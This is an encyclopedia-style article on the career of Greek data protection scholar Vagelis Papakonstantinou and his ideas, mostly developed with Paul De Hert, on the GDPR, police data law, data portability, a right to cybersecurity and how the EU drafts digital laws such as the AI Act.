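# Vagelis Papakonstantinou: career and ideas on data protection, EU digital law and AI

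## Career in legal practice, public office and academia

Vagelis Papakonstantinou is a Greek legal scholar and practising lawyer who works on data protection, the law governing what organisations may do with information about people. He is Professor of Personal Data Protection Law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). In Greece, he has served as a substitute member of the data protection regulator and as data protection officer of the governing party. By his own account, he also helped make several of the laws he writes about. His writing began with privacy and has since expanded to how the European Union (EU) drafts its technology laws, the legal status of computer programs, and a political philosophy of the state.

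### The laws behind the career

The EU has two main kinds of law. A regulation applies directly and in the same words in every member state, and a person or company can rely on it in court without a national statute. A directive sets a result and leaves each country to write its own law to achieve it, so the laws that implement one directive can be rather different in Greece and Germany.

For about twenty years, EU data protection was based on a 1995 directive. On 27 April 2016 the EU adopted its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known. They must also collect the data for a stated purpose and tell people what they are doing with it. In his foreword to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's annual report for 2016, *ΕΤΗΣΙΑ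 ΕΚΘΕΣΗ 2016* (2017), the Authority's president, Konstantinos Menoudakos, described the GDPR as a new law in substance, not just an update. He expected it to apply uniformly across the Union, apart from some mostly secondary matters left to national law.

Because of those leftovers, Greece still needed a statute, and Parliament passed Law 4624/2019 on 26 August 2019. The long title in the Hellenic Parliament's *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων Προσωπικού Χαρακτήρα, μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2016/679* (2019) shows the difference between an EU regulation and a directive. The statute contains "implementing measures" for the GDPR, which was already in force without it, and incorporates into Greek law a directive on police and criminal justice data, which needed a national law to take effect.

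The EU's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, is also a regulation. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, bans a few uses and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems.

Papakonstantinou spent about five years at the Greek data protection authority. Each EU country has such an authority, an independent public body that supervises the use of personal data.

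### Doctorate and legal practice

Papakonstantinou's earliest recorded career step is a doctorate, and his book *Self-Regulation and the Protection of Privacy* (2002) very probably began as his thesis at the University of Frankfurt. The bookseller Weltbild lists it with the subtitle "Diss. Univ. Frankfurt a. M. 2001", the usual German formula for a published thesis. A bookseller's catalogue is thin evidence on its own, but his page for the book places it in a series called "Frankfurt studies on data protection", and the Greek ministerial decision that appointed him to the Authority in 2016 describes him as a lawyer and Doctor of Laws. His university biographies do not name his first law degree. In the 169-page book, published by the German legal publisher Nomos, he is sceptical of leaving privacy to industry's own rules.

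He is a member of the Athens and Brussels bars, according to *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, a biography on the website of LSTS, his research group at VUB. He practises through MPlegal, a small specialist firm with offices in both cities, whose clients are mainly technology start-ups and mid-sized companies. He has also taught a course called "Entrepreneurship" on the University of the Aegean's MBA programme. In the Delphi Economic Forum's *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, a first-person biography, he says the course grew out of his work for such companies.

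### Law-making committees

Since the early 2000s, according to the newest of his biographies, the Cyber and Data Security Lab's *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, he has taken part in legislative and expert committees on six instruments:

- Framework Decision 2008/977/JHA, which set rules for personal data that the police and criminal courts of different member states send each other. (A framework decision was an older type of EU law, close to a directive.)
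- The EU directive on passenger name records, under which airlines hand booking data to national authorities that look for terrorists and serious criminals.
- Convention 108+, the modernised version of a data protection treaty that dates from 1981. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members.
- The GDPR.
- The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which replaced the framework decision and also covers what police forces do with data inside their own country. This is the directive that Law 4624/2019 incorporates.
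- Law 4624/2019 itself.

Three of the six deal with policing and criminal justice. In November 2019, three months after Parliament passed the Greek statute, he also gave two talks on it at a conference at the Athens Appeals Court, according to LSTS. One dealt with the legal grounds on which courts may handle data about convictions and offences. The other covered the chapter of the statute that binds prosecutors and criminal courts, including their duties and the rights of the people whose data they hold.

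The list of committees rests on Papakonstantinou's own biographies. An earlier version, the Brussels School of Governance's *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, claims a part in "all major" EU, Council of Europe and Greek laws on personal data, but the newest version has dropped the "all". Another biography, *Vagelis Papakonstantinou* from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, adds that he regularly represents the Greek Ministry of Justice before EU and Council of Europe law-making bodies. That would explain how a lawyer in private practice came to sit in such meetings. The ministry's *International Organizations and the Ministry of Justice* confirms that it represents Greece in Council of Europe committees on subjects within its remit, but it describes the ministry's work in general and does not name Papakonstantinou.

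Even if the biographies are accurate, a seat on a committee is modest evidence of influence. A national delegate presents a government's position alongside delegates from every other government, and the biographies do not record what Papakonstantinou argued for or whether any of it reached the final text. These processes can also be very slow. Greece became the 32nd state to ratify Convention 108+ only on 5 March 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Greece becomes the 32nd and Monaco the 33rd state to ratify Convention*. The treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force.

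### Public offices in Greece

His first public office was on the board of directors of the Hellenic Copyright Organisation, the state body that works on copyright law and policy. He served two terms. The older LSTS and IAPP biographies date his membership to 2013–2016, while the newest mentions two terms but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether those three years cover both.

A decision of the Greek justice minister dated 10 August 2016, reproduced in the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's annual report, made Papakonstantinou an alternate member of the Authority. Each alternate substitutes for one particular member, and he was the alternate for Konstantinos Lambrinoudakis of the University of Piraeus, an electrical engineer with a doctorate in computer science and, according to the Authority's *President of the Hellenic DPA*, director of a systems security laboratory.

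The Authority consists of a president and six members, all with alternates. No minister or other official can give them orders. Under the 2019 statute they serve a single six-year term, but Papakonstantinou was appointed before that statute and served until 2021. According to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Organisation and operation*, the Authority can also decide cases in smaller chambers of at least three people, and alternates count towards the three. Alternates can therefore take part in deciding cases.

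The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *ΑΠΟΦΑΣΗ 16/2019* (2019) describes one of them in detail. A navy captain had fallen out with the neighbour who managed their apartment block. The manager sent the navy a disciplinary report, complaining that the captain paid his share of the building's costs late and kept a motorcycle in the common part of the garage. He attached receipts for the payments as proof. The captain complained to the Authority that the manager had used his personal data without his consent and for a purpose unrelated to running the building. The manager replied, among other things, that the figures had already been posted on the building's notice board for anyone to read.

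The chamber met on 15 May 2019. The deputy president chaired it, and three alternates sat in place of the Authority's regular members. Papakonstantinou was the rapporteur, the member who presents the case to the others. The chamber decided unanimously that the manager did not need the captain's consent, because he had a legitimate interest in backing up his report, and legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. But he had collected the receipts to manage the building, and the GDPR also required him to tell the captain before using them for a new purpose. He had not done so, and the chamber reprimanded him.

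Papakonstantinou sat again on 26 February 2020, according to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *ΑΠΟΦΑΣΗ ΑΡ. 17/2020* (2020). His years there covered the whole changeover to the GDPR. When he arrived, the Authority still worked under a Greek law of 1997 and issued permits to organisations that wanted to keep files of sensitive data. It was also short of staff. Its auditors' department nominally had 14 lawyers and 11 computer scientists, but several of them were on leave or on loan elsewhere. Menoudakos warned in the annual report that without more staff and money, it would be very difficult or even impossible to apply the GDPR effectively in Greece.

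In 2021, the year his service at the Authority ended, Papakonstantinou became data protection officer of Nea Demokratia, the centre-right party then in government. A data protection officer works for the organisation that holds the data, advises it on the law, checks whether it complies and deals with the data protection authority on its behalf. The job is delicate in a political party because the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions. Older biographies present the post as current, but according to the newest, he held it until 2024. The research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists two short pieces he wrote with German co-authors while in the post, from 2022 and 2023, on how hard it is for an employer in Germany to dismiss a data protection officer.

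Cybersecurity is among his research subjects, but his biographies include no post at a Greek cybersecurity body.

### The Brussels chair and the lab

At VUB, Papakonstantinou belongs to the law faculty and two research centres, the group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) and the Brussels Privacy Hub. LSTS describes his main interest as data protection supervision, particularly cooperation between authorities in different countries, which is close to his work in Athens at the time. He has taught a course on European law and the digital transformation in the master's programme of the Brussels School of Governance and coordinated a summer academy on global privacy law.

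He also directs the Cyber and Data Security Lab, through which most of his funded research runs. EU-funded technology projects usually bring together universities, companies and public bodies from several countries. In the projects it joins, the lab works out whether what the group is building is legal. By the lab's count, he has joined more than two dozen such projects since 2018, some as an outside expert, with combined budgets above €100 million. (An older biography gives €60 million.) The larger figure adds up the budgets of whole consortia, so the share that reached VUB must be far smaller. The lab does not publish that share in his biography.

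Five projects on the university's portal were running in 2026:

| Project | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PopEye | October 2024 – September 2027 | Biometric identification of travellers at the EU's external borders |
| TORNADO | January 2025 – June 2028 | AI models for robots that handle small, soft objects |
| ORION | September 2025 – August 2028 | Risk-based, intelligence-led border management |
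| AMALTHEA | October 2025 – September 2028 | The role of gender in extremism and radicalisation |
| SALUS | November 2025 – October 2028 | Tools for police to extract evidence from internet-connected devices |

All of the projects except TORNADO concern security, so his research leans towards policing, as his committee work does. This puts the lab in a slightly awkward position. Its lawyers can point out legal problems while the design of border and police technology can still be changed, but they do so as partners in the consortia building it rather than as outside critics.

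The rest of his academic work is editorial. He edits a Nomos book series, The Regulation of Digital Technologies, whose volumes include a study of AI in German employment and, from March 2026, his own *Archipelago*, on the state and information. He co-edited a 1,241-page commentary on the GDPR, published in 2023, and is preparing a similar one on Convention 108 for the publisher Edward Elgar as sole editor. The Cyber and Data Security Lab's *Featured Books* also includes a much shorter 2024 book on EU regulation of digital technologies. He founded a VUB research paper series with nearly the same name as the Nomos series. In January 2026, the VUB series published long reviews of EU law on AI and on cybersecurity in 2025. That month he also became an editor of the Cyberspace Law eJournal on SSRN, a website where scholars post papers, often before publication.

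Many of his best-known ideas come from his work with Paul De Hert, a fellow professor at VUB and a member of LSTS. De Hert also holds a senior post in Metajuridica, another VUB unit, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *12 Similar Profiles*.

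## Data protection and cybersecurity law, much of it with Paul De Hert

### Why industry rules are not enough

Papakonstantinou published *Self-Regulation and the Protection of Privacy* in 2002, seven years before his article with De Hert on police data. Companies, academics and sometimes governments were then arguing that the internet industry should write its own rules, because new ways of doing business needed a new kind of regulation. Papakonstantinou defines self-regulation through the ideas of the "cooperative state", roughly a state that works by agreement with private groups rather than by command, and "market regulation", which means rules that come from the market itself. He concludes that self-regulation has very little to offer data protection. It can assist a data protection authority, but only alongside a data protection statute.

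A trade association's privacy code binds only the companies that join, and the association depends on fees from the members it would have to punish. Customers have nobody independent to complain to. If a statute and an authority back the code, it can usefully spell out what a general legal duty means for one line of business.

The contrast between law and self-regulation may be too sharp, though, since many schemes mix the two. Under a 1998 US law on children's online privacy, industry groups write guidelines and the government approves them. The GDPR is also a mix. De Hert and Papakonstantinou noted in *The new General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) that it gives codes of conduct and certification a prominent place and expects organisations to take the initiative in keeping their own data use lawful. This is fairly close to the role Papakonstantinou gave self-regulation in 2002, but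 it gives companies more responsibility than the word "assist" suggests.

### Police files and passenger records

The 1995 data protection directive did not cover the police or the criminal courts. The Framework Decision of November 2008 was supposed to fill the gap. De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2009) described it as "modest" in the title of their paper, *The data protection framework decision of 27 November 2008*, and asked whether it was a disappointment after the hopes raised by its first draft.

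They set out the Framework Decision's flaws most plainly in *The Police and Criminal Justice Data Protection Directive* (2012), a comment for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers. The decision covered only data that crossed a border, so it did not apply to a file that the Greek police compiled and used in Greece. It allowed exemptions from almost every data protection principle and created no EU supervisory body. The European Parliament had asked for both domestic coverage and a supervisory working party, according to EDRi's *Data protection framework decision adopted*, but the governments in the Council kept neither.

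The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, roughly took the other view, that a weak law was better than none. It described the decision as the first general data protection instrument in its field, but "only as a first step" (EDPS, 2008). De Hert and Papakonstantinou became less patient over time. In *The proposed Regulation and the construction of a principles-driven system* (2013), they and their colleagues called the decision practically unenforceable and "even harmful in its weakness".

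By then the Commission had proposed a replacement that also covered domestic police files. In the SCL comment, the two welcomed it as balanced and accepted that the police need a law of their own, because officers work with hearsay, keep data for a very long time and cannot always tell suspects that they are under investigation. But they argued that the line between commercial and police data is artificial, since the police can use data that a company collected for marketing. They wanted the rules to depend on how data is used rather than on who uses it. This is in tension with their acceptance of a separate police law, which preserves the line they called artificial. They also wanted stronger protections for individuals, such as a reversed burden of proof or a right to be told about the use of their data once an investigation has ended. The replacement became the Law Enforcement Directive,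 and the Framework Decision lapsed in May 2018.

Airline bookings are a good example of commercial data that police also use. In *The EU PNR framework decision proposal* (2010), De Hert and Papakonstantinou examined a 2007 plan for a European system of passenger name records and suggested safeguards for the next draft. The plan had already become obsolete in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, according to a later draft published by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

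The next proposal did not satisfy them either. They pointed out in the SCL comment that the whole system depended on assessing passengers to pick out suspicious ones, yet its single article on data protection set no conditions for doing so. The Commission argued, according to the summary in Parltrack's *Use of passenger name record (PNR) for law enforcement purposes*, that airlines already collect these data for their own business and that analysing them helps the authorities identify high-risk people. That is a fair answer to worries about collection, but it does not help a traveller whom the system has wrongly picked out.

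In 2014 Papakonstantinou and De Hert continued this work in *The data protection regime applying to the inter-agency cooperation and future architecture*, a study of data sharing among EU law enforcement agencies.

### Two verdicts on the GDPR

The Commission published its draft of the GDPR in January 2012, and De Hert and Papakonstantinou reviewed it that year in *The proposed data protection Regulation replacing Directive 95/46/EC*. They looked for merits and shortcomings in each basic element of data protection, from the definition of personal data to the duty to report a data breach. In the 2016 paper they examined nearly the same elements in the final text and also asked whether its provisions would achieve their declared purposes.

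The 2013 article, which they wrote with David Wright and Serge Gutwirth, shows the standard behind these reviews more clearly. It tests the draft against four principles: lawfulness, access to justice, transparency and accountability. The draft did well on access to justice because it let people sue a foreign company in their own country. But the four authors thought it was a step back on lawfulness. Under the 1995 directive, an organisation needed a legal ground such as consent and also had to follow rules of good practice, such as collecting data for a stated purpose. Only an explanatory note in the directive made clear that both requirements applied at once. The draft lost that wording, and the authors feared that companies would satisfy one requirement and ignore the other.

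At least one later case was decided the way they wanted. In the navy captain's dispute, where Papakonstantinou was the rapporteur, the building manager received a reprimand despite having a valid legal ground.

The text became weaker in places between 2012 and 2016. The Commission's demand that consent be "explicit" in every case failed. The 2016 paper also asks whether the rules on reporting breaches had become too flexible, and criticises the GDPR for keeping the old division between "controllers", who decide how to use data, and "processors", who handle data for them. That division assumes that one identifiable organisation is in charge, and such an organisation is often hard to find in cloud computing.

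Papakonstantinou and De Hert's view of the GDPR barely changed between 2012, when they called the draft a "cause for celebration for human rights", and 2016, when they still considered the final text a sound system. Their main reason was its legal form. The directive had left so much to national law that countries treated Google's Street View, for example, very differently. A regulation would end most of that. They even called the choice of a regulation perhaps the GDPR's most important contribution, whatever its provisions said, though they added that the provisions had merit too. Judging the GDPR mainly by its legal form sets a rather low standard, since a law can apply uniformly and still be weak.

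The campaign group Privacy International doubted even that the reform would make the law uniform. Its *New EU data protection laws* calls the reform "ok, but a tremendous missed opportunity". The group warned that the many national exceptions, especially a loosely worded one for the "general public interest", could leave the EU with 28 different laws again within a few years. The fear was exaggerated but not baseless, since Greece did need its own statute in 2019, although mostly for secondary matters.

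A more basic objection is that reading a law cannot show whether it works. The Dutch legal scholar Koops (2014) argued that data protection law works reasonably well mainly in simple cases, such as a small database that one organisation keeps for a clear, uncontroversial purpose. If that is right, a law can pass most of the two papers' tests and still do little about the companies people worry about most.

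Other scholars have often cited the 2016 paper *The new general data protection regulation*, which has 109 Scopus citations according to its Tilburg University page.

### Taking one's data to another service

In 2016 De Hert and Papakonstantinou thought the GDPR's right to data portability was not really a new right, because a person who withdrew consent would presumably get the same result. Two years later they called it one of the GDPR's most important novelties. The later view is more convincing, since withdrawing consent can stop a company from using data but does not give anyone a usable copy.

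Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive, in a structured and machine-readable format, the personal data they have "provided" to an organisation, and to pass them on to another. How much data this covers depends largely on how "provided" is interpreted. In *The right to data portability in the GDPR*, De Hert, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2018) describe a minimalist reading, which they call the "adieu" scenario, and an empowering one, the "fusing" scenario, which they consider "highly preferable".

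Suppose Anna has used one social network for ten years and wants to try a rival. The old network has the photos and posts she uploaded. It has also logged her clicks and used them to guess which advertisements might interest her.

On a narrow reading, Anna has provided only what she uploaded. She downloads her photos and posts, loads them into the new network if it can read the file, and closes her old account. The right has helped her leave, but her log stays behind, so the new network has to work out from scratch what she likes to see.

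On a broad reading, Anna has also provided the log, because her own activity produced it. The guesses about advertisements are a difficult case even on this reading, because the network made them and Anna never provided them in any ordinary sense. She can also keep both accounts and move data between them, so that the two services begin to work together for her. De Hert and colleagues hoped this would increase competition as well as people's control over their data.

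The GDPR's preamble is an obstacle to the fusing scenario because it encourages companies to develop interoperable formats but does not oblige them to run compatible systems. The old network may also have rights of its own. Borghi (2019) discusses possible conflicts with a company's database rights and trade secrets. A broader reading of the right to data portability makes these conflicts more likely. Graef, Husovec and Purtova, in *Data portability and data control* (2018), warned that lawmakers who might copy the right should consider its effect on incentives to innovate.

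Hardly anyone seems to use the right to data portability. IAPP's *Data portability in the EU* describes a survey of national developments in which most jurisdictions had nothing to report, while people have often relied on the older right to see their data. This falls short of the hopes of 2018, but it does not show that the narrow reading is correct, because a right that gives people only a file of old photos may not be worth the trouble.

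EU lawmakers have since extended portability through separate laws instead of relying on a broad reading of Article 20. *The right to data portability in the fair data economy*, from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, describes how the new rules cover data from connected devices and health data, including data that people did not "provide" themselves. Each law covers only its own sector, and *What if you move on from your AI companion?* looks for the gaps this could leave for people who change AI assistants.

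### A privacy agency at the United Nations

De Hert and Papakonstantinou praised the GDPR for what it gave people in Europe, but they were uneasy about its effect on everyone else. In the 2013 article, they remarked that the draft seemed to regulate the whole internet, because it also applied to foreign companies that offered goods or services to people in the EU. If every region did the same, companies would face conflicting rules, and people's protection would depend on where they lived.

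In *Three Scenarios for International Governance of Data Privacy* (2013), De Hert and Papakonstantinou proposed an international data privacy organisation, preferably a UN agency. Their model was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights. At first, the new agency could work without a new treaty, using guidelines on computerised personal data that the UN had adopted in 1990 and that the pair thought modest enough for most countries to accept. The alternatives in the article's abstract include leaving the law as it is and letting technology deal with public concern.

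The UN took a smaller step in July 2015, when its Human Rights Council appointed Joseph Cannataci as its first Special Rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who investigates and reports. Cannataci expected international law to develop gradually and ruled out a single all-encompassing treaty. In *Why the UN should be the world's lead privacy agency*, published by the IAPP, De Hert and Papakonstantinou called this sensible and perhaps even realistic, but said it "sets the bar too low". They argued again for an agency in *Moving Beyond the Special Rapporteur on Privacy* (2017).

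Convention 108 was the obvious rival, since countries outside the Council of Europe can also join it. They gave the Council credit for that, but thought that a regional body could not win over people on other continents. In 2014 they published *The Council of Europe Data Protection Convention reform*, which examined the revised treaty and commented critically on its worldwide ambitions.

The comparison with WIPO is the weak point of the proposal. WIPO took over binding treaties on patents and copyright that were already many decades old, whereas a privacy agency would begin with the non-binding 1990 guidelines, which governments could ignore. The slow ratification of Convention 108+ is also discouraging, because even a treaty with a finished text and willing members has made slow progress. Cannataci's gradual approach looks more realistic, although it doesn't solve the problem that De Hert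 and Papakonstantinou identified.

Brexit raised a similar problem in Europe. In *The rich UK contribution to the field of EU data protection* (2017), de Hert and Papakonstantinou urged Britain to stay with the EU model permanently. Failing that, they preferred an agreement on broad principles to a detailed technical one.

### A right to cybersecurity

Papakonstantinou wrote his 2022 article on cybersecurity by himself. Its abstract, in the Cyber and Data Security Lab's *New article on the need to introduce a new individual right*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. Cybersecurity as praxis is the work of protecting systems and people, such as installing updates or watching a network for intruders. Cybersecurity as a state is the protection that results when this work succeeds. The distinction matters because a person might have a right to this protection, but hardly to somebody else's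 routine work.

EU law mostly deals with the practice. In a policy chapter published by the European Liberal Forum (2022), Papakonstantinou objects that the EU's cybersecurity laws address only governments and large or important organisations. An organisation that breaks them may have to pay an administrative fine, but its customers gain no rights. The GDPR helps only when personal data are involved. Chiara (2024), in *Towards a right to cybersecurity in EU law?*, gives the example of ransomware that makes a person's device unusable without affecting any personal data. The owner has lost money, but nobody has breached the GDPR.

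Papakonstantinou rejects the simplest reform, which would add a few words about the digital environment to the existing guarantee of "liberty and security of person" in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He considers this too vague, because people have had thousands of years to learn what violence means in the physical world but only a few decades to learn what it means online. The new right would therefore need a detailed law to specify it, as the GDPR does for the right to data protection. He would put that law in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 or in a new regulation, without waiting for the treaties to change. The EU took the same approach to data protection, passing the 1995 directive under its power to regulate the internal market before the right entered the treaties.

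Chiara supports the right but sees problems with establishing it. Internet-connected devices blur the line between physical and digital safety, since an attack on a medical device can injure its user. This weakens the claim that cybersecurity is separate from ordinary security, although Chiara still thinks the two need different legal tools. The limits on EU powers are a harder problem. Adding a right to the Charter gives the EU no new power to legislate, and the EU can use its internal market power only where there is some obstacle to trade. Chiara concludes that a treaty change appears necessary, which would put the right much further off than Papakonstantinou suggests.

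A right to cybersecurity as a state is also problematic, because no bank or software company can guarantee that attackers will never get in. A workable right would probably have to require reasonable precautions, and compensation when they are missing, which would again treat cybersecurity as a practice.

The proposal had some precedents, although Papakonstantinou wrote that, to his knowledge, it was entirely new. Kilovaty had published *An Extraterritorial Human Right to Cybersecurity* in January 2020, and Chiara points to a 2015 Italian declaration that includes security on the web among its digital rights. Papakonstantinou's more specific contribution is his plan to establish the right in EU law, modelled on data protection.

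### The commentaries

Papakonstantinou and De Hert worked together again on a 2023 GDPR commentary, this time as editors, with the German law professors Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Gerrit Hornung. The commentary covers the regulation article by article, so a judge or lawyer can look up a provision and find an explanation of its wording, its history and the relevant cases. The biography from the Cyber and Data Security Lab mentions no reviews of the book and no court that has cited it.

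His commentary on Convention 108 is still forthcoming, according to the lab. The timing is awkward because the 1981 treaty remains in force while its modernised version lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

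## How the EU writes digital law, and what this means for AI

Papakonstantinou and De Hert thought well of the GDPR, but they did not want every later technology law to look like it. By early 2021 the European Commission was proposing such laws quickly, and the two began to comment on how it wrote them. Papakonstantinou published the first comment alone that January, on the European Law Blog. According to LSTS, the drafts of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act prompted it. Two joint posts followed, and the three posts grew into a joint article, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, which the journal *Technology and Regulation* published in May 2022. Their 2024 book of the same title has a part on each of the article's three ideas and a fourth on "a new paradigm for EU law".

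Papakonstantinou and De Hert claim that recent EU technology laws tend to share three features. They have official names (act-ification), they copy the GDPR (GDPR mimesis), and they are written with little regard for the national legal systems that have to absorb them (regulatory brutality). A law can have one feature without the others. The NIS Directive of 2016, on the security of computer networks, has no official name, yet they use it as an example of brutality.

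Besides the AI Act, most of their evidence comes from these laws, which were not yet in force when they wrote:

- The Data Governance Act sets rules for services that help organisations share data, and for people who donate their data for the public good.
- The Data Act deals with access to data, including data from connected devices.
- The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms and other internet services, for example over illegal content.
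- The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and business customers.

The two concede that this choice of laws is "highly selective, if not arbitrary". This selectivity weakens their argument about what "all, or most" new technology laws have in common.

### Acts instead of numbers

Most EU laws have only a number and a long description as their official title, so lawyers invent nicknames for them. Papakonstantinou and De Hert use "act-ification" for the newer practice of including a short name in brackets in the official title, usually one with the word "Act". The AI Act is an example because its title includes the words "Artificial Intelligence Act", whereas "Law Enforcement Directive" is only a nickname. In their sample, regulations have official short names and directives generally don't. They think the practice is limited to technology, although the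 European Climate Law, which they mention, is at least a partial exception.

They approve of act-ification because people can only rely on a law if they know it exists and can refer to it. They cite a 2019 survey in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR. This supports memorable names in general, but it is weak evidence for the word "Act", which is not in the GDPR's name.

The main objection to short titles comes from the EU's drafters. Heinemann (2022) notes that a 1998 agreement allowed short titles "where appropriate", but the EU institutions' later drafting guide advises against them. Its reasons are that EU laws already have numbers and that a second way of referring to them could cause inaccuracy. Papakonstantinou and De Hert, who would rewrite the guide, reply that the long titles are full of unnecessary information, such as the names of the institutions that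 adopted the law, and that the guide's example of a short title contradicts its advice.

A more political question is whether the names make the EU look like a state. Svobodová, in *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union*, asks whether they are a step towards a federal EU without any change to its treaties. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect something similar, since they think public attention will move from national laws to EU ones. But the use of regulations causes this shift, rather than the names. They blur this point later in the article when they write that EU law applies directly "by virtue of" act-ification, since a regulation applies directly whatever its title.

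### Copies of the GDPR

Papakonstantinou and De Hert count a law as an example of GDPR mimesis, or copying of the GDPR, only if it has three features. It must have its own terms for a decision-maker, the people affected and any intermediaries, like the GDPR's controllers, data subjects and processors. It must also have its own principles and specific rules, and set up a new system of public authorities to enforce them. Requiring all three is sensible because many unrelated laws define their terms or create an agency.

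The Data Governance Act is their clearest case. It introduces "data holders", "data users" and "data sharing". It also sets principles for data-sharing services, controls the sending of data outside the EU, and creates national authorities and a European Data Innovation Board.

The terms match less closely than they seem to, though. In the earlier blog post, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (2021), they matched data holders with the GDPR's data subjects and data users with its controllers. In the 2022 article they reversed the pairing. If the terms fit either way round, the laws may resemble each other only in having two sides, as most laws about transactions do.

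They also changed their view of the Digital Services Act. In the blog post, they found "not a trace" of the GDPR in it or in the Digital Markets Act. By 2022 they had noticed that the Digital Services Act creates national coordinators and a European board, so they called the copying partial. By their own test, neither law is a copy. They argue that lawmakers turn to the GDPR when they want to protect individuals, whereas the Digital Services Act descends from a directive on online commerce. This explanation is not very convincing, because they also write that the Digital Services Act protects consumers, and in the blog post they describe the Data Governance Act as a way to make more data available.

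One defence of copying the GDPR is that common tools make the law more consistent. Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer that the same company could be a "controller" under one law, a "data holder" under another and a "developer" under a third. But that complexity comes from new terms, and lawmakers could have avoided some of it by reusing the GDPR's terms. Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue more convincingly that people have learned from the GDPR to expect an authority that will hear their complaints and can fine offenders, so a new authority without similar powers will disappoint them.

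De Hert (2023) returned to the subject in *Post-GDPR Lawmaking in the Digital Data Society*, subtitled "Mimesis without Integration". The subtitle is probably a better name for the problem, since it attributes it to laws that resemble each other without fitting together. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, likewise finds that overlapping digital laws and shared responsibilities produce high costs and uneven enforcement, though it does not trace this to imitation. The Martens Centre (2025), a centre-right think tank, is more favourable, treating the GDPR, the AI Act and the two platform laws as one emerging body of law, with each dealing with a different source of power online.

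### The AI Act beside the GDPR

Suppose a Greek bank buys a credit-scoring program from an American company and uses it to refuse Maria a loan. Under the GDPR, the bank is the "controller" and Maria is the "data subject", with a right to see her data. Under the AI Act, the American company is the "provider" and has most of the duties for this high-risk system. The bank is the "deployer" and has some duties too.

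| Feature | GDPR | AI Act as adopted | Is it a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the EU | Covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them there | Covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market or whose systems' output is used there | Partly, but product-safety rules also cover imports |
| Risk assessment | Organisations assess their own risky uses of data | The law sorts uses by risk, and some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights | Only the second part |
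| National supervision | An independent data protection authority | Market surveillance authorities, which can be existing bodies | Mostly not |
| European board | Can make binding decisions in disputes between authorities | Advises and coordinates | In form, but not in power |
| Fines | Up to a share of worldwide turnover | Up to a share of worldwide turnover | Possibly, but EU competition law did this earlier |

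Papakonstantinou and De Hert worked from the 2021 draft, which defined a "user" as whoever operated the system for professional purposes. The bank was therefore a user, and Maria had no defined role. Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrongly matched users with the GDPR's data subjects, the passive people whose data is processed. They do acknowledge in a footnote that the draft, unlike the GDPR, gave users no rights.

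Much of the draft's vocabulary came from product-safety law. The EU uses a common template, the New Legislative Framework, for its laws on goods like toys and machinery. A manufacturer checks a product against the legal requirements, declares that it conforms and puts it on the market, where public authorities can inspect it. Importers and distributors have duties too. A high-risk AI system goes through much the same steps.

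The two authors answered this in another footnote. Product-safety law, they wrote, has no principle of accountability, does not require its authorities to be "impartial and objective", and has no body that resembles the AI Board. These differences show that the draft was more than a product-safety law, but not that the GDPR supplied the rest. The claim about principles is also doubtful. The GDPR lists its principles in one place, but Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, finds that the adopted AI Act has no explicit ones, only general ideas such as fairness and transparency behind its rules.

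The final text did move towards the GDPR in some ways. It added a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Maria's bank would have to carry out and which closely resembles the GDPR's assessment of risky data use. It also gave Maria a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the market surveillance authority. The AI Act is best described as a product-safety law with some data protection tools added, so the claim that it copies the GDPR is about half right.

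### Regulatory brutality

Papakonstantinou and De Hert define regulatory brutality as the "almost complete disregard" of national legal systems when the EU regulates technology. They object to the laws' content. Each law brings new terms, procedures, principles and agencies, which every country has to fit into a legal system that already has its own. They do not mean that the laws are cruel or that the EU breaks its own procedures, and they accept that national governments have a decisive say in the Council.

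They separate this from the primacy of EU law, the rule that EU law prevails when it conflicts with a national law. New areas of technology often have no national law for EU law to conflict with. It also differs from the question of how far a country may depart from EU rules. The AI Act may disrupt a country's arrangements for inspections or its civil service even if the country is willing to apply the Act word for word.

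Belgium is their best example. Before the GDPR, it enforced data protection through criminal penalties and civil lawsuits, and its data protection authority had no coercive powers. The GDPR forced it to adopt administrative fines. Most of the other examples are hypothetical, such as a new agency whose employees have trouble getting paid because it does not fit the country's public administration. The authors admit that these problems lie at the edges of the laws. The Belgian example also fits badly with their conclusion that brutality appears where no national law exists, because the GDPR disrupted a data protection law that Belgium already had.

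The Commission argued that the AI Act's uniform rules would prevent fragmentation, because AI can be part of any product that moves freely around the EU and no country can regulate it effectively alone. Papakonstantinou and De Hert largely agree. They call brutality a "necessary evil" that lets Europe respond quickly to new technology, as long as it does not break the basics of a national legal system. To mark that limit, they suggest either a new legal principle or an amendment adding respect for national identities to the EU treaty's article on consultation. The amendment seems too weak, because the Commission could consult and then propose the same law.

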